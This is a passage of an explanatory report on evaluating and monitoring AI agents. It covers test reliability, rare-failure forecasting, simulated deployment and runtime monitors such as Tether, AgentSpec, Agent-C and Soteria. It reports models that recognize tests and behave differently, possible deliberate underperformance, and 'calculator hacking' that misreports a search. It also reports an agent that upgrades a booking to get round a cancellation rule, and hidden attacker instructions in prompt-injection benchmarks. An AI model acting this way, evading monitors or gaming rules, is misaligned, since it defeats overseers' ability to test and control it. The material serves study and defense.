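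Newer models still give inconsistent results when they repeat the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. They found that over 24 months accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly. Their consistency score for a task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Scores were low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

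An agent that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task in one category right on all three attempts, and the best agent managed it for 11% of them. Those failures recurred from run to run, so they at least would be easy to find. (These studies mostly measure whether an agent finishes its task. An agent can fail at a task without breaking any rule.)

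Many published results come from a single run, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out, so they don't show how much results vary from run to run. Richard and colleagues say that testers of military agents can still support some narrower claims, including claims about measured run-to-run variance.

Repeated runs don't replace a variety of tasks. A developer could reach 3,000 episodes by running 30 tasks 100 times each. If one task in fifty always causes a leak, there is a 55% chance that none of those 30 tasks would cause one, and all 3,000 episodes would then be free of leaks. A test with 3,000 different tasks would include about 60 that cause a leak.

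### Forecasting the worst prompts

A prompt that produces a safe answer in one test might produce a dangerous one in 2% of runs or in one run in a billion, and a pass/fail result doesn't distinguish these cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences in probability to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behavior. A tester can estimate this probability by running the prompt many times, or by summing the log probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of a particular harmful sentence.

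The tester then takes the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, fits a curve to them, and extends the curve to a larger number of prompts. The curve is a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

Here $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, and $C$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. Suppose, for example, that one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in $n$, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for one prompt in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably record no failures, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one that elicits a failure a tenth of the time.

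Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, that figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all prompts' scores.

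These forecasts extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in the test, on the assumption that users' prompts come from the same population. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that assumption fails, and they extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Forecasting for a service with billions of requests from a test of 1,000 prompts would mean extrapolating much further.

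### Searching for failures

In adversarial search, often called red-teaming, people or programs rewrite prompts to find one that makes the system fail. Finding one proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use, since ordinary users might never write that prompt. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because it may have tried the wrong kind of attack or stopped at a weak prompt when stronger ones existed.

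Forecasts can help direct a search for rare failures. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. Their forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the two options produced very different results, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

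How often a failure occurs in ordinary use matters less when someone is attacking the system. If a hidden instruction in an incoming email makes the payments assistant reveal its user's address, an attacker can send that email to every user. The developer needs to fix such a fault even if it never occurred in 3,000 ordinary episodes.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers have tried to design a test that resembles real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count the misbehavior in these replies, and the researchers use the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released,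 they run the same graders on real conversations with it to check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that once caused trouble, covered only some of these. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests, for the kinds of misbehavior that both methods covered and whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated across releases (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

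For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was on average no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which takes much less computation. This was because many rates hardly changed. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation came closer in 8.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The main cause was that the simulated software around the model didn't match the real software. They estimate that with a perfect copy of that software, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

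Simulation has the same sample-size problem as any other test. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one.

Agents are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model use real tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools instead. When the imitator had no extra help, another model shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original run, the code files, past tool responses and read-only network services.

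Simpler simulations leave more untested. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system that runs 100 simulated customer-service conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls before release. The system uses a fake version of any tool that changes data, so it can't test delays, stored data or side effects. For the payments assistant, a fake transfer tool that always reports success would not reveal that the real transfer record updates too slowly to enforce the $500 cap.

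### Tests that do not resemble use

Every bound and forecast above applies only to the population the test cases came from. Suppose 2% of the assistant's real emails concern health, and the assistant leaks something in a quarter of those. If the tests contain no health emails, the assistant could pass any number of tests and still leak in 1 episode out of 200, five times the tolerated rate.

Recent logs of real use are the best remedy, but only a company with an earlier product has them. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. Forecasts this accurate are useful to outside auditors but are a rough guide for a release decision. A developer with no logs can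 run a small trial with real users before the full release.

Logs also go out of date. In OpenAI's data, misbehavior rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. People also find new uses for a more capable model, and old conversations don't include them. Statistical methods can correct for some differences between test and use, but only if their assumptions hold.

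### Models that recognize a test

A test with realistic tasks can still mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

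Li and colleagues measured an ability by questioning models directly, but a model may not use that ability while it is working. Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 both with and without direct questioning. When asked directly, it identified at least 98.9% of traditional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Without being asked, it reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, depending on the type, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The replayed conversations gave rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which is a strong reason to test with replayed conversations.

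Developers now report signs that a model can tell it is being tested in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found such remarks in about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts from one alignment test.

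A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the result only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. But obvious hazards may make a model both more cautious and more likely to suspect a test, so the suspicion may not have caused the caution. In one episode, the model went ahead with a pour after recognizing a simulated test and guessing that the test "probably wants the pour done".

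*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with conflicting results. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. In another, the same kind of edit had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Anthropic reported only modest effects on the behavior of Claude Sonnet 5. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning can't rule out that it did.

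Testing can greatly underestimate the rate of rare failures if a model recognizes when it is being tested. If a model recognizes 99% of its tests and always behaves well when it does, only 30 of 3,000 test episodes without a failure give any information about its behavior in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate in real use is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Some developers have responded by discounting the affected tests. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model so often recognized them as tests (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as Transformer reported. Six days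 after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Testers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. The researchers had also planted the behavior themselves, so the method might not work on behavior that arose by itself.

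Training a model to behave better can make its test results harder to trust. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, when OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, covert behavior became less common but the models became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the tests. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

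## Monitors that check each action against fixed rules

A runtime monitor is code outside the model that refuses forbidden actions, both in tests and in real use. This reduces the danger from a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. When the model proposes an action, the monitor evaluates it together with the record of what the agent has already done, then allows the action, blocks it, changes it or escalates it to a person. The model receives the result and proposes its next action.

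The developer then has to verify the monitor instead of the model, by showing that the monitor's code is correct, that every action passes through it, and that the agent can't alter it.

### Two rules in code

For the email and payments assistant, the transfer cap and the revocation rule fit in a few lines:

```
revoked = false
spent = empty table        (dollars, by recipient and day)

when the user revokes access:
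    revoked = true

when the model proposes an action:
    if revoked and the action is an email or a transfer:
        block
    else if the action is transfer(to, amount):
        day = date from the trusted clock
        if amount <= 0 or spent[to, day] + amount > 500:
            block
        else:
            add amount to spent[to, day]
            allow
    else:
        go on to the remaining rules
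```

A reviewer can check this by reading it, which is much easier than running 3,000 clean episodes. But small details matter. Without the test for negative amounts, a transfer of −$400 would make room for another $400. The monitor also has to handle one proposal at a time and update the total before it releases the money. Otherwise two $300 transfers to the same person could arrive together, and both would pass because the total was still zero. The table counts by recipient, so someone with two accounts under different names has two caps.

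### Routes around the monitor

The idea of a "reference monitor" dates from 1972. According to *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, it must get control at every event the policy covers, block events that would violate the policy, and be tamper-proof.

Controlling every event is hard when an agent has a command line. A monitor that reads only tool requests might receive "run report.py" and could not detect that the script uploads a customer list. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor from Google DeepMind that checks what a command does instead of how it is written. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, while a local proxy holds back any network traffic. Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic if the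 observed effects comply with the rules, and discards both otherwise.

Tether also attaches a sensitivity label to each file. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because the label moved with the copied data. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it contains data from the first. This avoids missed leaks but blocks some harmless actions.

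On two collections of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack in the runs whose actions it could fully trace. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. Tether does not trace background services and databases, but it can detect and block contact with them. The guarantee also assumes that the operating system, the proxy and the tracing software work correctly.

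### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

AgentSpec is a small language for writing monitor rules, built on a common framework for agents (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025, *AGENTSPEC*). Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. In one example, a proposed transfer triggers a rule that asks the user if the recipient is not a family member. The other possible responses are to stop, run a preset action, or have the model reconsider.

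The developer writes the conditions as ordinary Python functions. AgentSpec has no built-in counter, so a $500 cap would need a function that adds up the earlier transfers. The rule might then be one readable line, but a reviewer would still have to check the function it calls.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. In one, a simulated household robot received dangerous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. The rules reduced the share of these instructions it carried out from up to 79%, depending on the category, to zero. Its success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In another setting, which covered eight driving scenarios, every run with the rules obeyed the relevant traffic law.

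The third setting was a coding agent that received 750 risky requests. It tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The paper's figure of "over 90%" appears to exclude 58 programs in two categories where the agent's code didn't contain the relevant flaw. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless, and let those run.

Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while an agent's run took 10 to 25 seconds. This excludes any time spent waiting for a person to answer.

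The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, which partly explains the near-perfect results. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in new cases, but some were crude. One rule meant to prevent spills banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

### Agent-C: rules about order

Many rules concern the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before revealing an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system with built-in terms for such rules. `Before` requires an earlier action, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two actions in sequence. A rule can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to stored data, such as who owns an order.

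Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, a formal language with "for all" and "there exists". In simplified form, the identity rule becomes

$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{tool}_t = \text{get order} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t:\ \mathrm{tool}_{t'} = \text{find user} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{result}_{t'} = \text{owner of the order}$$

In words, whenever the agent looks up an order at step $t$, it must have identified the user at an earlier step $t'$, and that user must own the order.

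When the model generates a tool request, Agent-C adds it to the record and passes the record and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. If no continuation of the record could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the request and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can return to an earlier point in the text and regenerate only from there. With models accessed through a provider's API, it has to send the whole prompt again because providers don't expose the probabilities of all the tokens.

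The test used simulated customers of a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task without violating a rule.

| Model and tasks | Runs with no violation, without → with Agent-C | Successful runs, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
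| GPT-5, shop | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 hostile tasks for each business, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of the hostile shop tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. Zero failures in 34 tasks shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 8%. Stronger evidence comes from a proof that if the record complies with the rules, it still complies after adding any tool request that Agent-C returns. The proof assumes that no other process changes the stored data in the meantime.

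Agent-C is slower than AgentSpec. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no monitor. AgentSpec left violations in 16% of that model's shop runs and 21% of its airline runs, but it succeeded slightly more often than Agent-C on the airline tasks (39% against 36%). Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and an AgentSpec expert might have written better ones.

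### Soteria: checking the plan first

Blocking an action can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a system that blocks unsafe actions won't necessarily complete the task safely, and that no current system does both reliably at scale. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that addresses this problem by checking a whole plan before the agent calls any tool.

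Soteria uses two kinds of rules, tool contracts and policy rules. A tool contract specifies what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterward. For a payment tool, for example, the amount must be positive, and the tool must return a confirmation number. Policy rules cover sequences of calls and, like Agent-C's, are formulas in first-order logic. One policy rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after confirming that the customer hasn't flown any part of it.

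The model writes its plan as a small program with steps, branches and tool calls. A verifier called Dafny then checks that every call meets its contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. For example, a plan might look up a reservation, check that the booking is less than 24 hours old and cancel it. Dafny rejects this plan because no step checks whether any flight segment has already been flown. The model then receives the error message and has up to eight attempts to repair the plan.

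The model may still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each call as it happens. If the monitor blocks a call, the model looks in the plan for another option. If a tool returns a result that violates its contract, Soteria halts, because its checks relied on that contract.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks for an airline, for a shop, and from Toolathlon, a set of longer jobs involving files and documents. The table shows successful runs for two of the four models, with total rule violations in parentheses.

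| Model and tasks | No monitor | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52% (11) | 56% (7) | 88% (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 46% (17) | 38% (13) | 90% (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 12% (34) | 9% (30) | 19% (0) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34% (29) | 50% (8) | 60% (0) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 20% (25) | 19% (17) | 35% (0) |

The zero violation counts are due to the monitor, since GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks with verified plans but no monitor. This model's gain in success rate is less certain than it appears in the table. In five repeated runs with three planning attempts instead of eight, Soteria averaged 51% and AgentSpec 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

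Planning is Soteria's main expense. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 with no monitor, because Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 with Soteria. Planning typically added half a second to three seconds per turn, while the monitor's checks took negligible time.

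### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor can't enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors that only watch a program run and step in when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up at some finite point in the record of the run. These monitors have no information about what the program will do next, so they can't act on future violations.

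Ray proves a more exact result for agents whose actions can't be undone. The monitor must meet two requirements: it never lets a violation through, and it never interferes with an agent that is obeying the rule. Ray's Theorem 1 holds that a monitor can do both exactly when the rule is a safety property and the monitor's memory can track whether the record so far is still acceptable. (The theorem assumes that the monitor gets correct answers to any yes-or-no questions in the rule, such as whether a message contains personal data.)

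If the rule is a safety property and the monitor can track the record, the monitor can enforce the rule by refusing any action that would complete a violation and allowing everything else. For the other direction of the proof, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks the rule even though, at every step, the agent could still have gone on to comply. The monitor has to allow each step because an obedient agent might have started the same way, so it allows the entire sequence and fails to enforce the rule.

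For this reason, Ray's monitor can't enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually confirmed." Suppose the assistant pays the rent on Monday. The assistant hasn't broken the rule yet, since the confirmation could come on Tuesday or next year. If the monitor blocks the payment, it may stop an assistant that would have confirmed the payment. If the monitor allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the money has already gone. Software that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but Ray's monitor can only allow or block the payment, which takes effect at once if allowed.

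The developer can usually replace such a rule with one that a monitor can enforce, such as "confirm before paying" or "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A 24-hour deadline is less useful because it only sets a definite time for the violation, and the monitor can't keep that time from arriving.

Agent-C and Soteria accept rules that require a later action. Agent-C lets an agent open a file as long as the agent could still close it, and reports an error if the agent tries to finish with the file open. Soteria checks that the plan includes the required step and examines the record again at the end. Both systems can detect a missing step but can't force the model to take it.

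The condition about memory also rules out some simple designs. A monitor that stores only the last ten actions can't enforce the daily cap, because the assistant could send $500, write ten emails and send another $500. The contents of the record also limit what a monitor can enforce. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied formal rules to records from existing security benchmarks and found that the contents of the record mattered as much as the power of the rule language. For example, a monitor can't reliably enforce a rule about dollars if the record lists a transfer of 400 without the currency.

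Changing an action instead of blocking it doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules, according to Ray, although it can make wrong interventions less harmful. The same is true of escalating to a person who always gives a safe answer, but Ray proves nothing about people who make mistakes.

### Rules that never fire

Suppose a developer writes a rule to block transfers that take a recipient's total above $500, but leaves in a condition from an earlier draft that the total must be below $100. No total meets both conditions, so the rule never blocks anything. In testing it would produce no violations and no false blocks, so a tool that warned about such rules before deployment would be useful.

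Ray's Theorem 6 shows that if the rule language is powerful enough, no tool can determine for every rule set whether it will ever fire. Two counters are enough if rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero. A developer can then write a rule set that imitates any computer program and fires exactly when that program stops. A tool that worked for every rule set could therefore determine whether any program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The monitor can still enforce these rules one action at a time.

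Theorem 7 describes a more limited language in which the question can be answered. Its counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's counter is independent of the others. This language can still express spending caps, rate limits, identity checks before access, and the revocation rule.

Two shortcuts make the analysis possible. First, the exact figure no longer matters once a recipient's total has passed $500, so the tool needs to consider only 502 cases, which are the whole-dollar totals from 0 to 500 and "more than 500". Second, the tool can check one recipient instead of millions, because any transfers that take a recipient over the cap would also do so if the record contained no other transfers. The search can still take a long time for a large rule set, but it always finishes. A developer who wants this kind of check should avoid rules that compare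 one counter with another, such as "never pay the plumber more than the electrician".

### Obeying incomplete rules

A score of 100% means that the agent obeyed the written rules, which may be incomplete. For Soteria, this score is almost guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation in the test. He et al. report that while auditing their results, they corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. Before that audit, an agent could have violated the airline's policy without the monitor catching it or the score reflecting it.

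One of their airline runs shows how an agent can get around a rule. The customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the agent, which had no monitor, upgraded one of them to business class, which qualifies for cancellation, and then canceled both. The benchmark gave the run full marks, although He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit this workaround. Soteria would have blocked the cancellations until the agent checked for flown segments. But an agent that made the upgrade, looked up the reservation again and then ran that check would satisfy both of Soteria's cancellation rules. Stopping it would require another rule, such as one against canceling a reservation the agent has just upgraded.

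Formal proof helps only partly with this. Tether's rules are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so a developer can prove that the rules guarantee a broader property, such as no network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. Attempting the proof can reveal a gap between the rules and that property, but the developer still has to think of the property first.

He and colleagues went through each policy document clause by clause to check that every enforceable rule about changing data had a matching formula. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. The method is sensible for an airline with a written policy, but it misses any rule the policy leaves out.

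The choice of default makes a larger difference. Tether and Soteria's monitor both allow any action that no rule mentions, so if developers forget a rule, the monitor allows the actions it would have blocked. If an envelope instead lists the permitted actions and blocks everything else, most omissions cause false blocks, which users will notice and report. Even then, the agent can misuse a permitted action, as the assistant does when it sends ten strangers $500 each just before midnight and again just after. So developers still need to test the agent with the monitor running and read some of the runs in which the monitor blocked nothing.

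## Monitors that must judge what an action means

A list of permitted actions doesn't help enforce the payments assistant's first rule, because sending email is permitted and the violation depends on what the email says. No fixed check can recognize every form of personal data, such as the mention of dialysis in the message to the plumber. The monitor therefore has a judge score how likely each message to an unapproved recipient is to contain personal data, and it blocks any message that scores at or above a threshold.

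### Two kinds of error

The judge will sometimes be wrong, and the threshold determines which mistake is more common. Suppose the assistant writes one email to an unapproved recipient in each of 10,000 episodes, and 100 of those emails contain personal data.

| Block at a score of | Miss rate | Leaks | False-block rate | Acceptable emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (block everything) | 0% | 0 | 100% | 9,900 |
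| 20 | 2% | 2 | 30% | 2,970 |
| 50 | 10% | 10 | 5% | 495 |
| 80 | 35% | 35 | 1% | 99 |

At a threshold of 50, data leaks in 1 episode out of 1,000, which is the rate the assistant's envelope allows. But 495 of the 585 blocked emails are harmless, so the user will soon expect blocks to be mistakes. The leak rate also depends on how often the assistant puts personal data in emails. If it does so twice as often, leaks double even though the judge's miss rate is the same.

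Judge models differ widely in how many acceptable actions they block at a given miss rate. Ray tested several on 60 labeled tool calls. At thresholds where each missed 6% to 7% of violations, a 3-billion-parameter model blocked 58% of the acceptable calls and a 7-billion-parameter model blocked 3%. A judge's error rates also change with the task. Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, missed 15% of the violations in this set but 46% of a set of attackers' instructions, with a false-block rate of about 10% on both.

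### The best possible trade-off

Plotting the two error rates for every threshold gives a curve. Ray's Theorem 2 identifies the lowest curve that any monitor can achieve with given information. For each value $x$ of that information, such as the text of an email, the developer would compute a likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{violating})}{P(x \mid \text{acceptable})}$$

The best monitor blocks the values with the highest ratios first and stops when the miss rate falls to the tolerated level. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933.

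Suppose a monitor blocks a kind of email that makes up twice as large a share of violating emails as of acceptable ones, and allows another kind for which this ratio is 5. If it releases enough of the first kind to free 10% of all acceptable emails, it also lets through 20% of the violating ones. It can catch the same share of violations by blocking emails of the second kind, which blocks only 4% of the acceptable ones. The swap leaves the miss rate unchanged and lowers the false-block rate by 6 percentage points. A monitor is on the frontier, the curve of best trade-offs between the two rates, when no such swap remains.

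A longer prompt or a vote among several judges may bring a poor monitor closer to the frontier, but no wrapper that uses the same information can get below it.

New information can lower the frontier itself. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous coding tasks, each with a safe twin. The user's request and the agent's command are identical in both, but in the dangerous version the tool that the command runs also deletes or overwrites a protected file. A monitor that sees only the request and the command can't tell the twins apart. If it blocks 40% of the dangerous commands, it will block about 40% of the safe ones too.

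Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container, as Tether does. A judge, instead of fixed rules, then evaluates a short report of the effects. When the judge saw the full conversation but no report, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the report, these figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. When the effects were predicted by a model instead of observed, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the judge again blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Caper's tests did not include a tool that detects the container and delays its damage.

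Extra information helps only if the judge can use it. Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized call a higher risk score than the other in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, and one with half a billion parameters gave equal scores in all 123.

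### What a blocked agent does next

Developers usually measure a monitor's judgment on recorded actions, which stay the same whatever the monitor decides. In use, the agent learns that the monitor has blocked its action and tries something else.

Ray uses two imaginary agents to show why recordings aren't enough. Each agent makes two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score, so the scores provide no information. The first proposal is a violation with probability $q$. If the monitor allows it, either agent's second proposal is always acceptable. If the monitor blocks it, agent A's second proposal is still always acceptable, but agent B's is a violation with probability $p$.

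Without a monitor, the two agents produce identical records. To prevent every violation, the monitor has to block every first proposal from either agent, and every second proposal from agent B as well. The average number of acceptable actions it blocks per episode is

$$\text{A: } 1-q \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-q)+(1-p)$$

If $q$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.2, this comes to 0.9 for A and 1.7 for B. A developer could not determine which agent they have from records made without a monitor, no matter how many they collected.

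Theorem 3 shows how to find the best monitor if the developer has a complete, finite model of how the agent responds to blocks. A linear program, which optimizes a total cost under linear limits, calculates how often the monitor should block in each situation. The resulting monitor blocks a proposal when

$$\lambda p - w(1-p) \ge \Gamma$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the current proposal is a violation, $\lambda$ is the penalty for a violation, and $w$ is the penalty for blocking an acceptable action. $\Gamma$ is the extra future penalty expected after blocking the action compared with allowing it. If $\Gamma$ is always zero, the decision depends only on the current proposal.

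In Ray's small model, 40% of first proposals score high. Of these, 80% are violations, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. A blocked agent tries once more, and the retry is a violation 60% of the time after a high score but only 2% of the time after a low one. The judge gives the retry the same score in both cases. If at most 5% of episodes may be unsafe, a monitor that remembers what it blocked stops an average of 0.55 acceptable actions per episode, compared with 1.14 for a monitor with one fixed threshold.

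Ray had no such model for a real agent, so the next experiment ran an actual agent with and without monitors. The agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, worked on simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The data it read contained hidden instructions from attackers. Each condition had 949 episodes.

| | No monitor | Heavier gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
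| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The heavier gate, which used the 3-billion-parameter judge, clearly reduced attacks. But a gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also stop many attacks, so only part of the reduction is evidence that the judge could tell attacks from legitimate calls. In the 560 office episodes, no attack succeeded even without a monitor, yet the heavier gate blocked 85% of calls and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

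The lighter gate used the 7-billion-parameter judge, which had done better on the 60 recorded calls. Attacks fell from 45 to 30 with this gate, but the drop could be due to chance. In a rerun that paired 389 episodes with and without the gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those 22 to the gate, because a blocked agent can move on to a different harmful action. Some may instead be ordinary variation between runs, since the model's server wasn't perfectly repeatable.

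A good score on recorded data was a poor guide to how well a judge would protect a live agent. Ray had 23 judges score the same set of user requests and attackers' instructions, and none was significantly better than Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. When Gemma monitored the live agent on banking and Slack tasks, it didn't significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds tried.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

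For some rules, a monitor that waits for the forbidden step acts too late. Suppose a household robot must never leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Once the tenth minute has passed, the monitor has no action left to block. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) describes a monitor, first released as Pro2Guard, that estimates the chance of a future violation and intervenes earlier.

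A developer first chooses yes-or-no facts that matter to the rule, in this case whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the robot has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one abstract state, so three facts give at most eight states, however complicated the real kitchen is.

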